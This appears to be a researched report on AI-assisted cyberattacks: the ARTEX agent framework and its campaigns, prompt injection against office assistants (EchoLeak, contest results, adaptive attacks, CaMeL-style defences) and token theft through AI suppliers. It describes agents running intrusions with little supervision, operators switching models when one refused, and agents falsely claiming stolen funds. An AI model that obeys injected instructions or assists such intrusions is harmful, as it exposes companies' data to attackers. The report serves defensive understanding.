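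Unit 42 names neither the victim nor the attacker, and doesn't say whether anyone paid a ransom. The attacker claimed during negotiations to have used frontier models, but an extortionist has reason to exaggerate. Investigators found their own evidence of AI, including simultaneous calls to several models and structured notes that agents had passed to each other. AI was therefore very probably involved, but how much frontier models contributed to the attack's speed is less certain.

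Other cases from the same period involved even less supervision. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* summarises a separate Unit 42 investigation, published in July, of an agent running on a DeepSeek model. After one instruction from its operator, the agent chose its own targets by weighing each flaw's severity against how many people used the software. Check Point (2026), a security company, cites industry reports that one person used Claude Code and GPT-4.1 to break into nine Mexican government agencies and analyse the stolen data. The AI tools ran 5,317 commands over 34 sessions. Check Point was repeating other companies' findings, so its account is weaker evidence than its own investigation would be.

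### How ARTEX works

ARTEX is a scaffold for breaking into networks. A developer using the name Autumn-27 published it as a free public download in July 2026. It was intended for penetration testing, in which an organisation authorises someone to attack its systems and report the weaknesses.

ARTEX connects to outside models, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, and has none of its own. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* explains that the framework gives the model a command line, a shared record of discoveries and a planner that divides an intrusion into tasks for several agents. If the operator asked for access to a company's customer database, one agent might look for login pages while another tested a server, and the planner would use their findings to decide what to try next. If a model refuses to help, the operator can switch to another one and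 keep everything else.

On 13 November the FBI warned that attackers had used ARTEX since at least August against banks, governments, hospitals, manufacturers and others. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the alert said some intrusions had gone from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Microsoft had published the same figure in October, and Kiến Thức's *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc dùng AI tự động hóa tấn công*, a Vietnamese news report, says the FBI took it from Microsoft's data, so the warning doesn't independently confirm it. The figure describes the fastest intrusions, and typical ones may be much slower.

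Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October and denied any part in the attacks, but copies kept circulating. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, claimed ownership of ARTEX in November and began selling a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

### The South Korean thefts

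CrowdStrike, another security company, investigated attacks on South Korean financial firms that ran from late September to early October. It concluded with moderate confidence that the attacker was a Chinese speaker motivated by money. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* reports that the attacker used ARTEX, mainly with a DeepSeek model, to find flaws and break into particular services. The attacker got into one bank through a service where brokers check the progress of loans, and into another through a system that supports employees working on their phones.

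The attacker also asked Claude to help find Telegram groups where the stolen data might sell, according to the same report. The attacker used Claude Code with models from two other companies as well, so some of the work credited to Claude may have come from a different model.

The FBI says the thefts exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. News reports differ on which banks lost the data. Infosecurity Magazine names Shinhan Bank, with 25,000 people affected, and Yegaram Savings Bank, with 40,000. iAfrica names Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana. Both lists could be right if KB Kookmin and Hana account for the remaining 2,000 or so.

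A separate case may be much larger. iAfrica reports that South Korean police arrested seven suspects over attacks on more than 90 organisations, mostly carried out with ARTEX, and that the attackers stole about 8.2 million records. One person can appear in many records, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 67,000 people.

### The ConnectWise compromise

ConnectWise sells software to firms that manage other companies' computers. Its Cloud Backup product copies customers' email, files and chats from Microsoft 365, using broad permissions that each customer grants. One credential works for every customer, and on 15 October somebody used a stolen copy to sign in to customers' systems as the backup program.

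Microsoft attributed the attack to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state, and said the group had used ARTEX. ConnectWise agreed that a group of this kind appeared to be responsible, but it relied partly on information from Microsoft. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) gives a detailed account of what Huntress, a company that monitors smaller businesses for intrusions, found. The figures from Microsoft and Huntress measure different things:

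| Customer systems | What happened | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2,250 | The group tried to sign in | Microsoft |
| Nearly 1,000 | Huntress saw sign-in activity that may be related | Huntress |
| More than 300 of those | Sign-in succeeded | Huntress |
| 162 | Huntress confirmed unauthorised access | Huntress |

Some reports count attempted access as successful access. Infosecurity Magazine describes the FBI alert as saying the compromise "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customer systems, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* says the figure refers to attempted access. IBTimes is probably right, because Microsoft's own wording, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*, is "attempt to sign-in".

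Cybernews' *ConnectWise breach puts more than 300 companies’ secrets at risk* counts the successful sign-ins as more than 300 break-ins. Huntress had not established that the same operator was behind them. But 162 is a minimum, because the credential also worked for customers that Huntress hadn't confirmed, so dividing 162 by 2,250 would not give the attackers' success rate.

Unauthorised access doesn't prove that data was stolen. Huntress examined one system in detail and found no sign that anyone had opened email or files, though Microsoft doesn't log every way a program can read them. In one customer's system, a ConnectWise program gave itself administrator rights and, within about five minutes, added new credentials to two other trusted programs. Those credentials would have worked until 2028, even after ConnectWise cancelled the stolen credential.

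Another widely repeated figure, 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute, probably comes from a different part of the campaign. Microsoft recorded that peak on 11 October, when Storm-0940 was guessing passwords for 327 accounts at eight organisations. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Warns That China-Linked Hackers Unleash AI-Powered Cyberattacks on US Supply Chains* reports that more than 151,000 guesses failed and Microsoft saw none succeed. Huntress saw the later sign-ins with the stolen credential arrive a few seconds apart, or roughly 20 a minute.

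It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the ConnectWise compromise. Getting the credential was the decisive step, and ConnectWise had not established how the attackers did it. The sign-ins followed a fixed order, which Huntress took as a sign of an automated script working through a list. Agents may have helped most afterwards, by exploring each customer's systems and finding ways to stay in them. The potential damage was wide because the backup program, which was not an AI product, had permissions at so many companies.

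### Vapor Panda

On 17 October Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group that CrowdStrike has tracked since 2021, began its own ARTEX campaign. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) reports that the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, including foreign ministries, defence companies and telecoms providers. CrowdStrike confirmed further activity inside nine organisations, where the attackers installed a backdoor.

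CrowdStrike also told a news site that about 140 organisations had been compromised. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* explains that this figure is higher than nine because it includes organisations where CrowdStrike had only moderate confidence that an intrusion had succeeded. Nine is therefore a cautious minimum, and 140 is a reasonable but much less certain estimate.

ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, and a human operator gave it instructions in Chinese at decision points. In one case the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines without CrowdStrike's protective software. In an attack on a Greek government body, the operator supplied a directory copied from its mail server in 2022. The organisation had apparently never changed the authentication keys in it, so the agent could use them to read mailboxes. The agent then found settings for the internal network in an employee's sent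 mail and got into the network with another key, which the operator said came from a 2024 leak. The attack relied on old material that somebody had already obtained, though the agent may have used it faster than a person would.

Experts disagree about the attackers' skill. Rohit Nambiar of Google called the campaign a warning shot from unsophisticated "skids", people who rely on other people's tools, according to iTnews. Korea JoongAng Daily's *China-linked hackers target Korean foreign policy organizations using AI tools* reports that Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike considered the group sophisticated before it adopted AI. CrowdStrike has followed the group for years, so its view probably deserves more weight. If Meyers is right, ARTEX mainly let capable attackers pursue more targets, and the campaign gives little evidence of what novices can do with AI.

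The FBI says ARTEX enables people "with minimal technical expertise" to run complex attacks. The Vapor Panda and Storm-0940 cases are weak support for this, since both groups had been active since 2021. The South Korean cases might be better support, but the published accounts include little about what those attackers could do before.

### Inside the attackers' consoles

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) studied the control panels that attackers use, whereas most investigators see an attack from the victim's side. Ten of the panels had exposed their entire databases to the internet, including operators' instructions and agents' messages. *Program sam szuka otwartych drzwi w internecie* (2026), a Polish account of the research from Spider's Web, describes three of the attackers' campaigns.

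| Goal | Time | What the agents found | What was usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates for signing iPhone apps | About two weeks | More than 300, with passwords | 3 |
| Login details for game accounts | About 5 days | More than 190,000 sets | Perhaps 6,000 |
| Cryptocurrency | 4 days | 230 security findings | Nothing |

The estimate of 6,000 comes from a sample in which about 3.3% of the login details still worked. The certificate campaign used about 36 billion tokens, which cost $700 to $1,500, or about $230 to $500 per usable certificate.

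The cryptocurrency campaign had 292 objectives, and its agents produced 400,791 messages. IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the agents sometimes took a successful response from a website's interface as proof that they had stolen money. They found serious vulnerabilities and got into databases, but the attacker earned nothing. Counting the agents' messages or findings would greatly overstate what the campaign achieved.

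Three of these ten panels had American models set up, but Check Point saw refusals only from Anthropic's Opus 5.5. Its safeguards stopped it from helping, but the operator continued the campaign by switching to more permissive Chinese models.

The number of panels on the internet is a poor measure of crime. Check Point found 1,608 live panels, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 1,465. Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* reports that about 650 of the panels Censys found were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, which leaves about 815 that look like separate deployments. Some of these probably belong to legitimate testers, and attackers may have others that Censys couldn't see. Only 155 of the 1,465 also hosted something else that Censys classes as a threat, such as software for controlling hacked machines.

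By late November, Microsoft had observed Chinese and North Korean state groups using ARTEX. One was Salt Typhoon, which is known for spying on telecoms companies. TechRadar's *Microsoft says Chinese and North Korean hacking groups are now actively using* also links ARTEX to data thefts at three US intelligence agencies, including the CIA. That would be far more serious than the other cases, but the article says only that the attackers "apparently" used ARTEX. It also dates the tool's appearance to 2025, which is a year too early.

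### Faster attacks through old weaknesses

The cases are good evidence that models help attackers work faster and pursue more targets at once. Meyers said a person at a keyboard typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. Agents make many failed attempts, though, so more commands don't mean proportionally more progress. Microsoft described a better example, in which an agent took five minutes to go from searching public code for secrets to taking data from a company's store of cloud credentials.

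People can still slow an attack down. The security company Kaspersky found attackers using another free framework, CyberStrikeAI, in a separate campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. They broke in by hand and then did nothing for two weeks. Once they had installed the agent's software, it mapped the network in about five hours. A few days later it took less than an hour to move between machines, steal credentials and copy a database. Taking over the main administrator accounts took three to four days, so much of that time passed between bursts of activity.

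Most of the weaknesses were familiar. Microsoft said ARTEX "does not introduce new attack techniques". UA.News' *More than 800 exposed systems with Artex tool found online* reports that many of the attacks relied on weak or known passwords and accounts without a second login check. In tests, by contrast, the best models found zero-days and built difficult exploits. Attackers may lack access to those models, or may not need them while simpler methods work. The published cases are much better evidence that AI helps attackers exploit neglected systems than that it helps them defeat strong defences.

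The FBI found that DeepSeek models dominated in the ARTEX panels it knew of, and attributed this to their ability, low price and lack of visible safeguards. Planning agents used about 1.4 billion input tokens in one Vapor Panda intrusion. Those tokens would cost $27 to $58 at the average price per token in the certificate campaign, though Vapor Panda may have paid a different price.

ARTEX also doesn't hide its activity by default, and its rapid retries and bursts of requests stand out in a network's records. The UK's NCSC said such tools "trade stealth for speed" but warned that future ones might be stealthier. As with the Zero Energy runs, these signs help only defenders who react within hours.

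### Which attacks investigators see

The known cases probably underrepresent careful attackers. TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that CrowdStrike found the South Korean operation partly because the attacker had left prompts and session histories in publicly accessible folders. The agent in Unit 42's July case exposed its own files by mistake, and Check Point could study the ten panels only because their operators had misconfigured them. AI-assisted attacks in general may therefore be quieter and more successful than the ones investigators describe.

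Investigators may also miss AI involvement. A victim's records show commands and logins, which can look the same whether they come from an agent or a script. Anthropic could see GTG-1002 because the group used Anthropic's servers, but nobody can monitor an attacker that way when she runs an open-weight model on her own machines. CrowdStrike observed about 45 attacks involving agents in September and 126 in October before the month was over, but some of that rise may have come from investigators learning to recognize ARTEX.

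Other selection effects probably exaggerate the threat. Security companies choose which cases to publish, and a dramatic attack gets more attention than an agent that failed to log in. CrowdStrike, Microsoft, Check Point and Palo Alto Networks all sell protection against the attacks they describe, and Unit 42 ends its account of the ransomware case by promoting one of its services. Their estimates of how long people would have needed to do the same work call for particular caution because outsiders can't check them. These companies are more credible when they report findings that make the threat look smaller, such as Microsoft's statement that most of Storm-0940's targeting failed and Check Point's report that the cryptocurrency thief made nothing.

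## How outside text can take over a built-in assistant

The attackers who used ARTEX brought their own models, but if a company has an assistant that reads incoming email or web pages, an attacker may be able to use that assistant instead. She can do this by putting text where the assistant will read it, without logging in to it or finding a bug in its code.

### From an email to an action

Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to summarise the morning's messages. The scaffold combines the supplier's standing instructions, the employee's request and the messages into one long text for the model. One message comes from an attacker and includes, among ordinary sentences, a request to find the latest supplier contract and send it to an outside address.

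The model produces its output from everything in that text. If the output includes instructions to find the contract and send it, the scaffold carries them out using the assistant's account. The employee gets her summary, and the company's logs show actions that the account is permitted to take.

Scaffolds usually label where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to rank the user's request above anything a tool returns. But the labels reach the model as more text, and it has learned to respect them most of the time, not always. Databases had a similar weakness when programs pasted visitors' input straight into commands. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the input separately, so that the database never runs the input, but a language model has no separate channel for input.

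Ignoring every instruction in an email wouldn't work, because people want assistants to follow some of them. An employee might reasonably ask the assistant to "do what the landlord asks in his last message." The model has to work out which instructions the employee would want it to follow, and an attacker can make malicious instructions look like these.

In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) showed that an attacker could target a model by planting text where the model was likely to retrieve it, without using the victim's system. They called this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on code-completion tools. Early discussion of prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the person typing to the model.

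### EchoLeak

In 2025 the security research group Aim Labs reported that one email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software that can read an employee's emails and any files the employee can open. According to *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study named after the flaw, the attacker needed no account at the company and could not query Copilot directly.

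An attacker sent an employee an email containing hidden instructions. Later, the employee asked Copilot a question involving sensitive information. Copilot drew on the email along with other material, and its answer included an image whose web address contained the sensitive data. Browsers fetch images automatically, so displaying the answer was enough to send the data out.

Microsoft had defences against each part of the attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, a filter removed external links from Copilot's answers, and the browser refused to load content from unapproved domains. The attack got past all of them. It satisfied the browser rule by sending the image request through a domain that Microsoft had approved. The attack resembles an exploit that combines several software flaws, except that its first step relied on a model following instructions in an email.

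The case study calls the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open a link or an attachment. The employee only had to ask Copilot something, as in normal use. EchoLeak shows that this kind of theft was possible in a widely sold assistant with several layers of protection, but not that criminals were doing it.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives a simple test for whether an assistant is open to this kind of theft. The software developer and blogger lists three conditions:

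- it can read private data
- it takes in content that an attacker could have written
- it can communicate externally in a way that could carry the data out

Copilot met all three conditions. The third is easy to overlook because few people would think of displaying an image as a way to send a message. In principle, removing any one condition prevents the theft. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode mainly addresses the third.

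The test covers data theft, but an attacker can also do damage without stealing any data. In one scenario from a public hacking contest, text in a marketing email gets an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the employee may miss the deadline.

### Whether more capable models resist better

A more capable model might be better at noticing that an instruction didn't come from its user, but it might also be better at carrying out whatever instructions it finds. Much of the public evidence on this comes from contests run by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models.

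*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an AISI-sponsored contest held in March and April 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants beat every model repeatedly. Instructions hidden in outside material worked in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the model.

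More capable models were somewhat harder to trick overall, but there were so many exceptions that the paper found little consistent link between capability and resistance. GPT-4.5 was about ten times the size of GPT-4o and scored higher on tests of general ability, yet it wasn't correspondingly harder to trick. Extra reasoning before answering helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all.

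A later contest tested only attacks delivered through outside text. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if it worked and the assistant's final answer gave the user no sign of it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates can't be compared with the 27.1% from 2025 to measure progress, because the scenarios, scoring and models all differed.

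Dziemian and colleagues compared the success rates with the models' scores on a test of difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to trick (a correlation of −0.31), but this could easily be chance. With only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to +0.3, so a fairly strong benefit from capability remains possible.

Capability alone does not make a model resistant to attack. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science test, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were harder to trick, with attack success rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Dziemian and colleagues concluded that a developer's training methods seem to matter more than a model's capability.

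These figures are weak evidence of how often real attacks work. Participants could see the conversation up to that point and knew which action they had to trigger, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. A few skilled participants also accounted for many of the successes.

### What the newer figures add

Later results vary greatly between developers. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a comparison from Anthropic's safety document for Opus 5, based on a Gray Swan benchmark. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol was only slightly lower than the 20.8% for OpenAI's previous, less capable model, GPT-5.5.

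In OpenAI's own tests, instructions hidden in outside content succeeded against Sol, a version of GPT-5.6, 3.77% of the time on average, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). They succeeded slightly less often against two other versions, Terra (3.32%) and Luna (2.94%). In Anthropic's comparison, however, Sol was the most robust of the three. Since the order of even these closely related models depends on the test, small differences between developers' figures mean little.

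Developers also choose which prompt injection results to publish. VentureBeat compared their safety documents in 2026 and found that Anthropic reported results for four kinds of use, including results from repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for one kind of use, and Google's document for its Gemini 3 models had no prompt injection results.

Independent benchmark results can depend on how a takeover is judged. *INFUSE* (October 2026) reports that injected text took over an average of 19.6% of runs according to an AI judge, but 15.4% according to a simpler automatic check. Most of these benchmarks also leave out the protections around a finished product. Gray Swan has begun to address this with a public bounty for attacks on production agents, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a participating model.

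Fewer than 1% of the attacks collected in earlier contests succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that writes new attacks for each target, to find out whether this meant the problem was solved.

Researchers at Google DeepMind used a group of 16 AI agents as the attacker. Each agent writes a piece of text, tries it on the target model, sees how close it came and revises it. The agents share notes and can look up the best attempts so far. The researchers ran the attack on 100 scenarios in which the aim was to trigger a harmless but irrelevant action. In one, the user is booking a tutor and the injected text gets the model to record blood-pressure readings. If the action were harmful, the model might refuse for that reason alone, and the test wouldn't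 show whether it could tell who had given the instruction.

The table shows how often each model resisted all 150 attempts, with separate columns for attacks written by a weaker model and a stronger one.

| Target model | Attacks by Gemini 3.8 Flash | Attacks by Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
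| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 | 7% | 1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3% | 1% |

Google's newer models were much harder to trick than its older ones, but a more capable attacker erased a good part of that gain, cutting the resistance of Gemini 3.8 Flash from 73% to 34%. Argon resisted the weaker attacker in every scenario, but in only 66% of scenarios when the attacker also used Argon and had up to 320 attempts.

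The open-weight models did very badly, although they are highly capable in other ways. Skill at attacking software doesn't seem to make a model hard to trick. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests building browser exploits, while Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 22.3%. Yet GLM-5.3 held out against Argon in only 1% of scenarios, compared with 34% for Flash.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the protections that Google puts around its models, and their attacker got detailed feedback on every attempt. A stranger emailing a company would not get that feedback, but could buy a subscription to the same assistant and practise on it.

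More capable models can be much harder to trick, but mainly when their developers have trained them to resist prompt injections. More capable models also give attackers better tools for writing those injections.

### Why a low success rate can still be serious

An attacker may need to send only one email per attempt. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At 4.7% per attempt, that chance would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after a hundred.

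Real attempts aren't independent, and published results allow a comparison. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others come from the Opus 5 document that Schneier quotes. The two sources probably used different sets of attacks, so the table doesn't show how much Anthropic's models improved after Opus 4.5.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured success | If independent |
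|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are lower than the formula predicts, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. An attacker who has failed 50 times is probably facing a hard scenario, so further attempts will probably fail too. The formula therefore overstates how much repeated attempts help against a single target, but they still raised the chance of success from 4.7% to 63%.

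An attacker can also spread her attempts over many victims. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, sending one email to each of 10,000 companies with the same assistant would work about 20 times. The true number could be far lower, because she wouldn't know what each employee would ask or which tools each assistant had. She could try to compensate by sending a million emails instead.

A long run of failed attacks is reassuring only if future attackers resemble past ones. Willison (2026) discussed a case in which 6,000 attempts to hack an AI assistant had all failed. If those attempts were a fair sample of future ones, the true success rate would probably be below 0.05%. Willison agreed that developers' training seemed to have made injection much harder. He still advised against using a model where an injection could do irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated method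 might succeed.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model on examples of injection until it learns to ignore them. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that this made Gemini considerably harder to trick without significantly affecting its performance on normal tasks. However, Google was assessing its own model, and it added that no model is completely immune.

OpenAI trained a separate model, GPT-Red, to invent new attacks, then used it to train GPT-5.6 Sol. After that training, Sol failed against about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red generated. That figure may understate Sol's vulnerability, because Sol was trained against the same model. Its failure rate was about 75 times as high for instructions hidden in outside content. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust" to prompt injection than Sol but gives no figure.

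Defences often look stronger in their makers' tests than they are. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) re-examined 12 published defences, some against injection and some against users who try to get forbidden answers. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had generally used fixed lists of attacks or methods not designed for the defence being tested. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence and beat most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

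One defence repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks beat this defence about 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to it succeeded more than 95% of the time. Many of the adapted attacks presented the unwanted action as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user asked. Repeating the request doesn't stop these attacks, because they make the unwanted action look like part of fulfilling it. Against a model trained specifically to resist injection, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

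Filters are separate programs that scan text going into or out of the model. Nasr and colleagues tested four, and attacks adapted to get past them beat three more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. The injected text often looked like a routine office notice, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also have blocked a lot of genuine email. Filters already raised more false alarms than the other defences, and a company's staff have to retrieve the messages that are wrongly blocked.

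Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort it would take. They gave their attackers plenty of computing power and, in attacks on filters, a confidence score after each attempt. They still thought filters were worth having because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

Adding layers of safeguards to a model can considerably reduce the share of attacks that succeed. Anthropic tested its browser agents against an attacker that got 100 attempts in each setting. Attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 alone, 7.6% with the company's older safeguards, and 1.4% with improved ones. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. It is too early to call the problem solved, because that result is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2% and Anthropic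 built the test itself.

### Limiting what injected text can do

A company can also assume that some injections will succeed and design the assistant so that they do little damage. Kurakin et al. and Dziemian et al. both recommend adding such protections rather than relying on the model alone.

Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", from October 2025, builds on Willison's conditions. Under the rule, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: take in untrusted content, access private data or sensitive systems, and change things or communicate externally. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise. The office assistant could then read outside email and search the company's files, but an employee would have to approve anything it sent.

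The rule reduces how much an assistant can do on its own. If it asks for approval 50 times a day, it saves less work, and the employee may start clicking "yes" without reading the requests. The rule also leaves some risk, because an agent with no private data can still do harm if it reads web pages and can act on them.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) proposes CaMeL, which gives the assistant something like the separate channel that databases have. Only one of its two models can plan actions, and that model never reads outside text. The other reads outside text but has no tools.

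Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send last year's contract to the caterer. The planning model turns the request into a short program that finds the contract, gets the caterer's address from it, and sends the file there. The reading model opens the contract and returns an address. If somebody has hidden an instruction in the contract to send the payroll file as well, the payroll file isn't sent, because the program contains no such step. The hidden text could still make the reading model return the attacker's address. CaMeL therefore tracks where each piece of data came from, and a rule can block the email or require the employee to confirm an address taken from an untrusted file.

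On AgentDojo, a standard set of office-like tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with these guarantees, while an unprotected system completed 84%. The protection therefore reduced the number of completed tasks by about one-twelfth. Somebody also has to write the rules, and overly strict rules lead to the same stream of approval requests. Microsoft's FIDES, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* mentions, also controls where information may flow.

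Such designs work best when the assistant can plan the task before it reads any outside text. They are less suited to requests like "do what the landlord asks in his last message", where the plan depends on that text. They also don't check whether the text is true. If a forged invoice gives the wrong bank details, CaMeL can flag that the details came from an outside email, but the employee still has to notice that they are wrong.

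## What a compromised assistant or AI supplier can reach

Designs like CaMeL limit what an assistant does after reading hostile text. A company can also limit what the assistant can access, which reduces the damage no matter how an attacker takes control.

An attacker can gain an assistant's access without tricking the model, by stealing credentials from the supplier. The supplier usually stores credentials for the systems its product connects to.

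### One assistant, four connections

Suppose the office assistant starts with access to one employee's mailbox. The company then connects it to the shared files, the customer database and finally the code that runs its website. The table shows what an attacker in control of the assistant could do through each connection.

| Connection | With full access | With read-only access |
|---|---|---|
| Mailbox | Read mail and send it as the employee | Read mail, including password-reset links |
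| Shared files | Copy, change or delete files | Copy files, including any passwords in them |
| Customer database | Copy, change or delete records | Copy records |
| Website code | Add code that the company's servers will run | Copy the code and any keys left in it |

Read-only access stops an attacker from deleting the customer database or planting a back door in the website, but she can still copy everything she can read. If she can read an employee's mailbox, she can also ask another service to reset the employee's password and then read the link it sends.

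If an employee has to approve every outgoing message, an attacker can still make the assistant read the whole database but will have trouble getting the data out. The company could also limit the database connection to the record of the customer whose request the employee is handling. An injected instruction would then expose one record instead of, say, 200,000.

A compromised assistant may be able to reach systems the company never connected it to, because one system often contains a way into another. For example, an assistant that can read shared files could get into a database if someone left the database password in one of those files. Permission to change code may give the widest access, because the servers that build and run the code usually hold passwords too.

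### Access without a password

Most of these connections rely on access tokens. When the employee connects the assistant to her mailbox, she chooses what it may do, and the mail service issues a token, which is a long string of characters. The assistant sends the token with each request, so the mail service doesn't require her password or a second login check. OAuth is the usual standard for this. An API key does a similar job for a program and often works until someone cancels it.

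Tokens are safer than giving the assistant a password, because the employee can restrict what a token allows and cancel it without changing the password. But most tokens work for anyone who has them. Many expire within hours, so the supplier also stores a longer-lasting "refresh token" that it can exchange for new ones. A thief who steals the refresh token may be able to keep getting new tokens.

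A supplier with a thousand customers may hold thousands of access tokens, so one break-in can expose systems at many otherwise unrelated companies.

### Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many of these companies connected it to Salesforce, where they keep sales and support records. According to the law firm McDermott's client alert, *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, attackers got into the development platform of Drift's owner, Salesloft, between March and June 2025. They stole the tokens that connected Drift to its customers' other software.

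Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the attackers used those tokens from 8 to 18 August to count the records in each company's Salesforce system and export large volumes of them, including support cases. They then searched the stolen data for passwords and keys to cloud services. Larsen and colleagues believe these credentials were the main goal. A chatbot connected only to sales records could therefore have led an attacker to a company's cloud servers.

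Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August, but Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft's alert that day asked customers to reconnect Drift and did not mention the token theft. Some customers may not have realised until Google's warning six days later that they also needed to change any passwords stored in their Salesforce records.

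The attackers didn't need to send the chatbot any messages, so a much better or worse model would have exposed the same data. A similar theft in June 2026 involved Klue, which sells market research software. BetaKit's *Klue hack leads to customer data breach* reports that an attacker used an old credential, reportedly from a limited pilot in 2022, to reach customers' data in Salesforce and other services. The password manager LastPass was among the companies affected.

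AI can still increase this risk by giving companies a reason to connect more of their systems. IT Brew's *Vercel breach indicates larger issue of outdated security* (2026) describes how attackers got the credentials of an employee at Vercel, a web hosting company, through the Google Workspace connection of Context.ai, an AI platform. They then got further into Vercel through settings that the company had classed as non-sensitive. Ted Shorter of the security company Keyfactor told IT Brew that connecting products with long-lasting keys was standard practice and that AI was encouraging more of it. He gave no figures, and his company sells tools for managing such credentials, but the incentive he describes is plausible.

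### The LiteLLM package

LiteLLM is free software that passes a company's requests to models from different developers, so it often has access to keys for several AI services. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP used it to steal credentials from other companies' machines.

Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026) explains that the group started with Trivy, a free program that checks software for vulnerabilities. On 19 March, the group used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. LiteLLM's build system installed Trivy automatically, which let the group steal the tokens that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new releases. Five days later, the group published two malicious versions of LiteLLM.

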